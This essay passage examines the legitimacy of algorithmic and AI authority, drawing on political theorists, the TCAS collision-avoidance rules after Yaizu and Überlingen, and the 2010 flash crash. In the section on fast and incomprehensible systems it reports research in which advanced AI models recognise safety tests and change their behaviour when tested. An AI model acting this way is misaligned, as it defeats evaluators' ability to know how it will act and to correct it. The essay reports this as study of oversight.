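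Danaher gives three reasons why the systems are hard to understand. Companies and governments keep many of them secret. Machine-learning systems form their own rules from data, and making them easier to interpret seems to involve trade-offs. Engineers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so the result depends on how they interact. Lawmakers could reduce the secrecy, although Danaher doubts this will be easy. The other two reasons don't apply to a system that follows a few published rules. The argument also needs a comparison with whatever the software replaced, because an official's hunch can be just as hard to scrutinise.

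### Resistance and accommodation

Danaher thinks blocking or dismantling algorithmic systems would be difficult, because the technology that feeds them data is everywhere. He thinks it would also often be wrong, because these systems do a lot of good. Smart grids make better use of renewable energy, and data-mining helps understaffed tax offices find evasion. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that automated profiling could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though he notes that designers can build their own biases into the software.

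The alternative is to keep the systems and help people follow them. Danaher considers four ways to do this:

- **Human review.** The European Union's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But reviewers may be unable to interpret the system. If only experts can, citizens have to defer to the experts, which brings back epistocracy.
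- **Enhancement.** Drugs or implants might improve people's reasoning. Modest improvements would not be enough to follow a system that works with billions of data points.
- **Sousveillance.** Citizens could turn recording devices on the authorities. This would give them more data but no explanation of what an algorithm did with it.
- **Personal AI assistants.** Most people would depend on whoever built their assistant. In the human–computer chess teams that he discusses, top players could even be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often, so partnership may encourage deference.

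He allows that a combination of measures might work. The law could limit public systems to those the most capable people can understand, while enhancement and education help everyone else catch up. But he expects technical and political obstacles, and his overall conclusion is pessimistic.

All four proposals try to help individuals follow or check a system's decisions. None gives the public a say beforehand in the system's aims and limits, as a standing mandate could. A mandate would restore some participation but less understanding, because parliament can cap how many honest payments the filter stops even if no one can explain why it stopped a particular one.

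### Who owes an explanation

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks this argument oversimplifies. He holds that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to breaches of duties to the public and of the public's rights. He argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense. The usual standards of legitimacy therefore apply to them with less force than to human rulers, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

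The claim that opacity matters because it leads to breaches of duty is plausible. English criminal juries give no reasons for their verdicts, but few people think this makes the verdicts illegitimate, presumably because defendants have other protections and no right to reasons.

The claim about algorithms is less useful to anyone who operates one. A minister who conceals her reasons wrongs the citizens she owes them to, while a program has no duties to anyone. But if a benefits office has a duty to explain its refusals, it still has that duty after buying software that gives no explanations. Volkov's argument is strongest for an imagined government run by software that nobody is accountable for. That lack of accountability might then be the new ground for illegitimacy that he is looking for.

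In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) studies algorithmic intermediaries, the systems through which people now deal with each other, including social networks, search engines and cloud services. Besides carrying messages, these systems can monitor the relationships they connect and intervene in them in real time. Lazar attributes the resulting power to people, and treats a person's dealings with a company's bot as, for now, dealings with those who steer the company or deploy the bot. He would not abolish this power, but says it must serve justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and belong to people with the authority to use it.

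Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises Lazar's view that those who design and deploy systems with such power owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to determine that she is governed legitimately.

The customer whose rent payment failed needs to know who authorised the filter, what it is for and how she can challenge it. A technical account of the system, such as a list of statistical weights, would not meet this duty because it would contain none of that information. She also needs to know roughly which factors count, because even a properly authorised filter would be objectionable if it penalised people for their religion. Danaher's demand that people be able to scrutinise the factors therefore still applies, but in a weaker form.

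An explanation can also leave people as powerless as before. Two common proposals are counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have changed the outcome, and transparency, which means disclosing how the system works. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that both create problematic relationships of dependence, and proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise power. With a counterfactual explanation, for example, the bank might tell the customer that a smaller payment would have gone through. She could then get past the filter next time but would be no better placed to question its rules.

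### Performance and the right to decide

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that much writing on automated decisions mistakes something else for legitimacy, for example by treating public acceptance as proof of it. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt think beliefs about automated systems are especially unreliable because people stop questioning services they use every day, computers seem objective, and companies withhold the relevant information. They still consider perceived legitimacy useful because campaigners can use it to pressure an operator.

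The other mistake is to treat accuracy, fairness, efficiency or expertise as the source of legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow a distinction from Lazar between who exercises power, how they exercise it and what they use it for. Accuracy and fairness concern how power is exercised and do not establish who may exercise it, just as being better with money than a friend does not give someone the right to take over the friend's finances. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that making a system fairer without asking who may decide can strengthen an operator who should not have the power.

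The example of the friend is weaker than Stone and Mittelstadt need, because Raz could agree with it. His test does not cover matters that people may reasonably want to decide for themselves, such as their own finances. A fraud filter protects customers from other people, so its performance may matter more. Stone and Mittelstadt also accept that good ends can justify a particular use of illegitimate power. They think apartheid South Africa was right to enforce its laws against murder, although the regime was illegitimate. By the same reasoning, it may be right to leave an unauthorised filter running while parliament decides who should control it.

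They also don't think every automated system needs new authorisation. An employer with the legal power to hire and fire can generally use software to do so. New authorisation is necessary when automation changes who has power or what power they have. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, changed both. It gave a private company, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention, and it let judges rely on risk scores that made their own decisions more opaque. It is unclear how large a change has to be, since almost any new tool alters its users' work.

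Stone and Mittelstadt then ask which theories could supply the missing authority:

- **Consent** may be enough for minor services that people know about and can refuse. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so systems that rely on consent are most likely to be illegitimate for them.
- **Public reason** works best for constitutional fundamentals. It tends to give out on detailed questions, such as how many people who would not have reoffended a court may detain to prevent one crime. It may do better where a system has become part of society's basic structure, or where everyone affected belongs to a group with many shared beliefs, such as a profession.
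- **Democratic authorisation** seems to them the most promising, because it gives citizens equal influence even when they cannot agree. They do not claim that it would make the results fairer.

### Alignment and Meta's Oversight Board

Researchers call an AI system "aligned" if it pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. Abiri distinguishes alignment from legitimacy, which he says depends on who has the right to set those objectives and whether the public accepts that right. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could therefore provoke a political crisis.

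His evidence is social media, which made it much easier to speak and organise but left people asking why a few companies should set the rules. This is weak evidence that a system can perform well and still face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also complained about what the platforms did, such as spreading abuse and false information.

Abiri's argument about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is stronger. Meta set up the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its content decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri grants that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but he argues that they can legitimate only how Meta moderates speech, not why Meta, or a board it created, should have so much power over public debate. A payment company could likewise set up an excellent appeals panel without showing why it should write the rules.

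He proposes three principles for closing this gap:

- **Integration:** a body that the society already recognises as authoritative, such as a legislature or regulator, makes the important rules or supervises the code that contains them.
- **Familiarity:** the public can find the rules and the reasons for them in plain language and in forms they are used to, with a record of changes.
- **Contestation:** affected people can get a prompt and impartial second decision from someone with access to the evidence and the power to put things right, and successful challenges can change the rules.

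None of these requires anyone to explain every output. Where such explanations are impossible, Abiri would accept stable published principles for the whole system, short letters giving the reasons for significant decisions, and a reliable way to appeal.

The weakness in Abiri's argument is his definition of legitimacy as the belief that power is rightful. He cites Stone and Mittelstadt approvingly, but they warn against defining it this way. The definition is open to Beetham's objection to Weber, since it means Meta could become legitimate through good public relations. Abiri also cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which putting a policy in legal form made respondents in China see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. He warns against "legitimacy-washing" by organisations that exploit such effects, but he needs some standard besides belief to call it washing.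 His argument about the Oversight Board works better as a claim about who has the right to rule, whatever users think.

### Cognitive comparability

The theories discussed so far assume that people could evaluate a ruler's decisions if they had enough information. Rost calls the underlying assumption "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of rulers and the people they rule. People must be able to assess the reasons for political decisions in Rawls's theory, recognise arbitrary interference in Pettit's, and judge an authority's record in Raz's.

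To test what happens without this parity, he imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution. It has a limited constitutional role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can override it and must periodically renew its authority. He assumes it tries to do its job. He then applies six requirements, each of which he considers necessary.

| Dimension | What it requires | Result for the imagined AI |
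|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | The authority discloses and justifies its conduct and faces sanctions | Failure that technical progress might resolve |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might resolve |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and constrain it | Structural failure that needs new theory |
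| Subsidiarity | Authority stays at the lowest level that can use it effectively | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| Institutional resilience | Failures stay contained and the wider system keeps working | Structural failure that better design might repair |

Subsidiarity fails because legislatures would keep handing tasks to an AI that did them better, especially in a crisis. Independent reviewers might prevent this by enforcing legal limits on its role. Resilience fails because everyone would depend on one AI, so Rost suggests using several that check each other. He sees no comparable fix for the other two structural failures. If humans cannot understand the AI's reasoning, citizens cannot judge whether its reasons are acceptable. If the AI can outperform them at everything, they may be unable to use a formal right to override it.

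An automated system's failure of legitimacy is structural only if its reasoning is incomprehensible, meaning that people could not follow it even with full access. If the reasoning is only opaque, people lack the tools or access to see how the system reasons, which engineers or lawmakers might fix. Rost concedes that technical progress could resolve the problem if it turns out to be opacity.

He also argues that the usual checks stop being independent of one another. A central bank may disclose little about its reasoning but still have to answer to legislators, who can influence the choice of its leaders. When overseers cannot evaluate an AI, its disclosures, its justifications and the threat of sanctions all become less useful.

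The proposed repairs may be harder to carry out than the table suggests. Reviewers who enforce the AI's limits would have to assess its arguments for exceeding them, which requires understanding they lack. Rost himself says that enforcing these limits leads back to the problem of corrigibility.

He also considers the objection that his argument is circular, because democratic theories require understanding and he has imagined a ruler that nobody can understand. He replies that the test isn't rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on the same six dimensions. But a test can distinguish well between human institutions and still rule out every superhuman one from the start. He discloses that he directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI under such asymmetries.

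### Scores for six existing arrangements

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a companion preprint, applies the same dimensions to six existing arrangements. It orders them roughly by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers. The exception is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and is included only because people often propose it as a model for AI.

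| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sentencing algorithms | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| The EU's AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
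| IAEA nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The FDA, the American medical regulator, does best among the AI cases. It can recall devices, and it can approve a range of future software changes in advance, so that only changes outside the range need a new review. The UK institute tests advanced models but fails on corrigibility because it cannot compel a company to change or withhold a model. The companies' commitments do worst because the companies set their own standards, test themselves and interpret the results.

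Rost alone made these ratings, using a framework he designed, and he flags some of them as borderline. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination are the most consistently strained dimensions. Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six arrangements, legitimacy in four, and accountability, corrigibility and resilience in three each. If another analyst raised one legitimacy rating from "strained" to "adequate", legitimacy would tie with those three.

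The ratings also do not show that more capable AI causes the strain. Excluding the IAEA, the rows of the table have 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 strained or failing ratings, from top to bottom. The worst-scoring commitments cover some of the most capable systems, but they are also voluntary and recent, whereas the FDA has statutory powers and long experience. Rost acknowledges that his sample cannot separate these explanations and offers the patterns as hypotheses for other analysts to test.

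### Fast systems and incomprehensible systems

A protective relay disconnects a power line when the current exceeds a set limit. It can do this in a fraction of a second, before anyone could intervene. People can still understand how it works, because its rule fits in a sentence and engineers can study it for months before they install it.

Rost points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works. People understand how the relay works, by contrast, but cannot stop it in time. Speed therefore mainly makes corrigibility and resilience harder to achieve, and any limits must be set beforehand. Speed doesn't prevent people from assessing or contesting the relay's rule, so the two failures that he thinks need new theory do not arise in systems that are merely fast.

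Most of the other objections are also weaker here. The public can scrutinise the factor that the relay uses, as Danaher requires, and the grid operator can explain it, as Lazar requires. Stone and Mittelstadt's question about who may decide is still open, because a lower limit protects the line better but cuts customers off more often, and somebody needs the authority to choose between these risks.

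The opposite case is a system that takes a week to assess a prisoner for parole but whose reasoning nobody can follow. A parole board would have plenty of time to intervene but no good basis for deciding whether it should.

Real systems do not always fit neatly into one category. People can study a relay only if its owner lets them see the settings. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, but trade-secret protection kept defendants and courts from examining it. Rost thinks compulsory disclosure would solve this kind of problem, because the obstacle is legal.

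Simple devices can also be hard to understand in combination. A network of 40 relays, each either open or closed, has about 1.1 trillion possible states. Engineers can simulate the most likely ones, but they may miss a sequence that causes a blackout. This problem doesn't depend on machine learning or superhuman intelligence, and it is close to Danaher's point about interacting algorithms.

Having time to study a system also helps only if it behaves the same in use as in tests, as a sound relay generally does. Rost cites research in which advanced AI models recognised safety tests with almost 80% accuracy, and he reports that such models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Evaluators could study such a model for months with full access and still not know how it will act in use.

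## Aircraft collision avoidance

Like the protective relay, the collision avoidance system on airliners acts too fast for anyone to supervise but follows a rule people can understand. When two aircraft are about to collide, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Since 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow its instructions even if an air traffic controller orders the opposite.

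### How TCAS works

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, calls this kind of equipment an airborne collision avoidance system, or ACAS. Airlines mostly use an American design called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). The United States made it compulsory on airliners with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, and Europe began to require it in 2000. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, explains how it works:

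1. TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude.
2. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and its direction from the antenna.
3. Every second, it estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed.
4. If the aircraft are going to pass too close, a voice says "traffic, traffic". Above 20,000 feet this happens 48 seconds before closest approach. The crew look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre yet.
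5. At 35 seconds, the voice says "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that the crews get opposite orders.

Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,000 knots will meet in 36 seconds. At high altitude, TCAS would issue its avoidance order one second later. If they were closing at 500 knots, they would meet in 72 seconds, and the first warning would come after 24 seconds. The time calculation is misleading when aircraft converge slowly, so TCAS also reacts to any aircraft within a minimum distance.

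The order is officially called a "resolution advisory", though it is less optional than the name suggests. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. They have about five seconds to start it, and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. Each aircraft can move about 700 feet vertically in the remaining 30 seconds, so two that started at the same altitude would pass roughly 1,400 feet apart if both crews kept going. TCAS never orders a turn. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments, explains that the direction TCAS measures is not accurate enough.

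### Yaizu, 2001

On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 was climbing near the Japanese city of Yaizu while a DC-10 cruised at 37,000 feet. According to Eurocontrol's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022), a controller cleared the 747 to 39,000 feet without realising their paths would cross. He noticed the conflict when the aircraft were about 10 miles apart and told the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet. At the same moment, TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

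The 747's pilot followed the controller's instruction to descend because he could see the DC-10's contrail, thought that descending would take him clear of it, and assumed that the controller had considered all the traffic. The DC-10's crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The two aircraft converged in excellent visibility, descending at similar rates, with each crew watching the other aircraft.

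At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's crew descended faster. The 747 passed about 130 feet below the DC-10. All 677 people on the two aircraft survived, but the sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747 and threw a drinks cart through the cabin ceiling.

Investigators calculated that if the 747's crew had followed TCAS, their plane would have been at about 37,800 feet when the two aircraft crossed. They also found that at such speeds and heights, pilots can hardly judge another aircraft's motion by eye until it is very close.

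### Überlingen, 2002

The Japanese investigators' report is dated 12 July 2002. Eleven days earlier, the same conflict of orders had killed 71 people over southern Germany.

On the night of 1 July a Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was flying freight to Brussels. The two aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet, in airspace that Zurich controlled. One Zurich controller was working at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing the computer system, so he had no on-screen collision alert or direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich without getting through.

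The BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begin to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
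| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

When TCAS issued the instruction for the Tupolev to climb, the two aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, so they were about 36 seconds from meeting. A copilot on the Tupolev who had no duties on that flight pointed out the instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, although it was to their left, and went back to a delayed Airbus he was also handling.

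TCAS could in principle have reversed its instructions once the Tupolev was clearly descending. But its designers had allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, because pilots would stop trusting a system that kept reversing its instructions. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending almost level with each other, so they never met that condition. Europe now requires a later version that can reverse its instructions in such cases.

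### Why the machine's order comes first

The aircraft collided because the crews followed different authorities. Either authority's order alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when it hit the Boeing, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that stayed at 36,000 feet.

Ranking the controller first would probably not have worked as well. The controller had given the Boeing's crew no instruction to descend or hold their height, so they would probably have followed TCAS under either ranking. A controller also has to speak to both crews to coordinate them, whereas TCAS gives both their orders at once. According to ICAO's letter, controllers may not know that TCAS has issued an order. A crew that ignores TCAS, according to the same letter, leaves the other aircraft less protected than if the crew's own aircraft had no TCAS, because the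 two systems have already coordinated which aircraft climbs and which descends.

A controller is also poorly placed to take over in the last 35 seconds. At Zurich the radar picture could be 12 seconds old, the first instruction took nearly 8 seconds to say, and a crew may need another 5 to respond. That leaves about 10 seconds for the controller to decide and the aircraft to move. TCAS is designed to give an order only after normal separation has failed, so by then the controller has usually missed a better chance to separate the aircraft.

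The rules in force in 2002 did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or a controller when the two conflicted. ICAO's training guidance said to follow TCAS, and a technical annex warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction. But the procedures for pilots said only that TCAS was "intended to assist" them, left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority", and did not cover what to do if a controller ordered the opposite.

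Other manuals were also unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's manual ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and called TCAS an additional instrument, but also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS orders. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller had priority. The BFU listed the inconsistent rules among the causes of the accident and found it understandable that the captain thought his decision was correct.

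In its letter of 30 August 2002, ICAO asked governments to act urgently so that pilots would follow TCAS over a controller. It then consulted them on stricter wording. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) reports that governments widely supported the change and that ICAO's governing Council approved new pilot procedures for use from 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, according to the wording Eurocontrol quotes.

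The BFU went further in May 2004, asking ICAO to make all its rules on the subject consistent, check that users complied, and develop an automatic link to notify controllers when TCAS issued an order.

### ACAS X

Engineers wrote TCAS's decision rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they specify how bad each outcome would be, and a computer calculates in advance the best instruction for every situation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator.

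The calculation treats an encounter as a series of one-second steps:

V(*s*) = min over *a* of [C(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, including the difference in height, the vertical speeds and the time left. The action *a* is a possible order, or no order, and C is its immediate cost. P is the chance that situation *s*′ will follow one second later, and V is the lowest expected total cost from a given situation. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, filling in a table. In flight, the system looks up the order with the lowest expected cost, allowing for errors in its measurements.

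Engineers make a value judgement when they decide how much worse a near-collision is than an unnecessary order. If, for example, they treat it as 10,000 times worse, the system should give an order whenever this cuts the chance of a near-collision by more than 1 in 10,000. A higher ratio would make the system more cautious, but it would also produce more false alarms, and pilots might start to ignore them.

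ACAS X went through the same kind of approval as other aircraft equipment. Developers first tested the system in flight and in many simulated encounters. In 2018, RTCA, an American body in which regulators, airlines and manufacturers draft technical standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa. ACAS X is harder to understand than TCAS because nobody could read its whole lookup table. But the table does not change in flight, so engineers can test exactly what an aircraft will carry, and regulators can question the penalties used to compute it.

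### The limits at low altitude

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found systemic failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management.

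The jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no order to climb or descend because of its altitude limits, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. Under the limits described in ICAO's letter, TCAS gives no orders at all below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where there is little room to manoeuvre. The helicopter had no integrated system to warn of traffic. Its crew believed they had the jet in sight, much as the 747's pilot had relied on his eyes at Yaizu.

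ACAS Xr, a newer collision avoidance system for rotorcraft, might have helped. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that equipping the helicopter with it in simulations cut the risk of a near-collision by more than half, without lowering the altitude at which the jet's TCAS stops issuing instructions. ACAS Xr was still in development in January 2026. Niles, in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*, writes that it would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react, compared with about one on the night. Even then, if the crew took the five seconds that TCAS normally allows, the aircraft would have had only three seconds to move.

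Near the ground, safety still depends mainly on controllers and route designers. The FAA has permanently closed the helicopter corridor. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that investigators also want collision avoidance systems installed on new aircraft and retrofitted to existing ones.

### Why pilots and governments accept it

Most passengers have probably never heard of TCAS, so they can hardly have accepted its authority. Pilots, airlines and governments have accepted it, and the obvious explanation is its track record. ICAO wrote in its letter that monitoring had shown a significant contribution to safety in numerous actual events, but it gave no figures and had itself adopted the standard. Yaizu and Überlingen, though only two cases, are better evidence for ranking TCAS's orders above controllers' instructions, because those orders would very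 likely have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed them.

Track record also can't be the whole explanation, because TCAS depends on pilots obeying it. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen followed its instructions and died because the other crew did not. TCAS became more reliable when governments gave its orders priority, so its reliability and authority are harder to separate than those of most automated systems.

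TCAS's narrow task probably matters more. TCAS has authority for less than a minute, and only over climbing and descending. When the danger has passed, a voice says "clear of conflict" and the crew return to the controller's instructions. Everyone on both aircraft also wants the same result, whereas the payment filter protects some customers but disadvantages others. TCAS therefore fits Raz's service conception unusually well, since the BFU concluded that a pilot facing an order has no better basis for deciding than TCAS itself.

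A published rule also helps if it is clear. Before Überlingen, six ICAO documents dealt with TCAS, but a crew could not tell from them whether a TCAS instruction or a controller's instruction took priority.

Pilots may refuse a TCAS order if obeying it would clearly endanger the aircraft, and a warning that they are about to hit the ground takes priority over the order. They may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, even if they think they can see the other aircraft. The discretion to refuse is worth having because TCAS cannot detect aircraft without working transponders or account for every problem on board. But widening it much would be a mistake, given what happened when pilots had "full authority".

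Independent investigation does most to make the system answerable. The BFU had no power over ICAO, but it criticised ICAO's rules paragraph by paragraph, as well as the management and the people on duty at Zurich. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the control centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. However, such investigations are slow. The Yaizu report took more than 17 months and came out after the Tupolev and the Boeing had collided.

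### The missing vote

No electorate has voted on whether a machine's instructions should override an air traffic controller's. The counterargument is that elected governments delegated the decision to ICAO. They joined ICAO by treaty, ICAO consulted them before changing the rule, and their own regulators apply the rule. They can also notify ICAO where their national rules differ, as Russia had done over rights of way.

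This chain of delegation is real but weak. The people who discuss such rules are mostly aviation officials whom few voters could name. Opting out can also mean losing access to other countries' airspace. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, but the Tupolev's operator had to install it to fly to Europe.

Even so, the objection has little force against the order to climb or descend, since it is hard to imagine anyone opposing an order meant to prevent a collision. It is stronger against decisions about who gets protection, which weigh safety against cost and so should not be left to engineers alone. From 2000, Europe required the equipment on aircraft with more than 30 seats or weighing over 15 tonnes, but lighter aircraft with 20 to 30 seats could fly without it until 2005. Letting a military helicopter fly near a busy runway without an integrated traffic alert is a similar choice.

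## Automatic halts in electronic stock trading

Stopping or cancelling a share trade usually helps the buyer or the seller at the other's expense, whereas two crews on a collision course want the same outcome. American exchanges both stop and cancel trades, under rules written largely in response to the flash crash of May 6, 2010.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The regulators did not name the investor, but Mother Jones (2010) identifies it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas.

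Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Trading volume was a poor guide to the number of buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800, even though no new buyer had arrived.

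*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the joint final report issued in September 2010 by the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes two liquidity crises, or shortages of people willing to trade, first in E-mini stock-index futures and then in individual stocks. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the E-mini contracts and soon began to resell them, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

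The price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, the last six of them in five milliseconds. It reached a low of 1,056, according to CME Group, which runs the E-mini market. At that moment CME's "stop logic" paused trading for five seconds. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that this function stops the market when the latest price is about to trigger a chain of automatic sell orders that would move the E-mini more than six points. The price rose once trading resumed, and by about 3 p.m. most stocks were back near their earlier levels.

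The sell order is unlikely to explain the whole crash. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. American authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to such "spoofing" in 2016. *The Flash Crash*, a set of research slides based on E-mini trading records, cites a survey in which over 80% of American retail advisers blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. The slides conclude, however, that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded on 6 May much as they had on the previous three days.

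Individual stocks kept falling after the futures began to recover. Many firms' systems had stopped trading because prices were moving so strangely, and the only bids left for some sell orders were "stub quotes". Dealers post these quotes at absurd prices, such as one cent, to meet a formal duty to quote, and never expect anyone to accept them. Bids for shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, and shares in the auctioneer Sotheby's sold for $99,999.9999.

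The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a volatile stock, but other exchanges did not have to slow down with it. The NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, at 2:45:52. Orders went elsewhere, and the stock hit its low of $39.37 about 83 seconds later. CME blames this rerouting, though it runs a rival kind of market and was campaigning for uniform rules. The regulators were less sure, noting that nearly 83% of the securities with the most extreme prices did not trade on the NYSE at all.

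### Cancelling trades after the event

The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. They cancelled a trade if its price was at least 60% away from the security's last price at or before 2:40. About 70% of the affected securities were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like a single share.

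After the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the exchanges and FINRA decided to cancel trades priced at least 60% away from a reference price. For ordinary errors in one or a few stocks, they usually chose a threshold between 10% and 20%, according to the CFTC and SEC.

The choice of a 60% threshold determined who lost money. Procter & Gamble had fallen about 36% from a 2:40 price of roughly $61.65. Somebody who sold 100 shares at the low received about $2,230 less than they had been worth minutes earlier, and the sale stood because only trades below $24.66 qualified for cancellation. Somebody who sold Accenture for a cent got the shares back. In ETFs alone, investors made 8,054 trades at between 20% and 60% below the 2:40 price. A 20% threshold would have cancelled all of them, but under the 60% threshold they stood, so the sellers bore the loss and the buyers kept the shares at those low prices.

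Short sales made up 74% of the cancelled trades below five cents, so the cancellations did not mainly rescue small investors who had panicked. A short seller sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later. One who received one cent for a $40 share would have lost nearly $40 on it if the trade had stood.

Cancellation can also hurt the people whose buying ends a crash. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares of a $40 stock at $15 and resells them at $35, for a profit of $20,000. If the exchange cancels her purchase but lets her sale stand, she has to replace the shares at $40 and loses $5,000. In the next crash, she may wait to buy until the exchange has announced its threshold for canceling trades.

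FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-04* shows that before the crash the SEC had approved rules for cancelling trades in cases that included trader errors and system malfunctions. On the day of the crash, the SEC and CFTC said they were working with the exchanges on steps "pursuant to market rules". Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports that traders afterwards filed numerous petitions to cancel trades. The exchanges could also reasonably say that nobody had written a rule with a crash of this size in mind, and that a high threshold for cancellation left most trades in place.

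The exchanges had a standing mandate to cancel bad trades, but it did not limit their discretion. It let them define a bad trade when they could already see who would gain and who would lose. The SEC (2010) said they had acted "in a process that was not transparent to market participants". Even if they chose the 60% threshold impartially, this was the kind of unchecked power that Pettit calls domination. A member of the public who sold at 59% below the 2:40 price could not have the trade cancelled, and had reason to suspect that this was more than bad luck.

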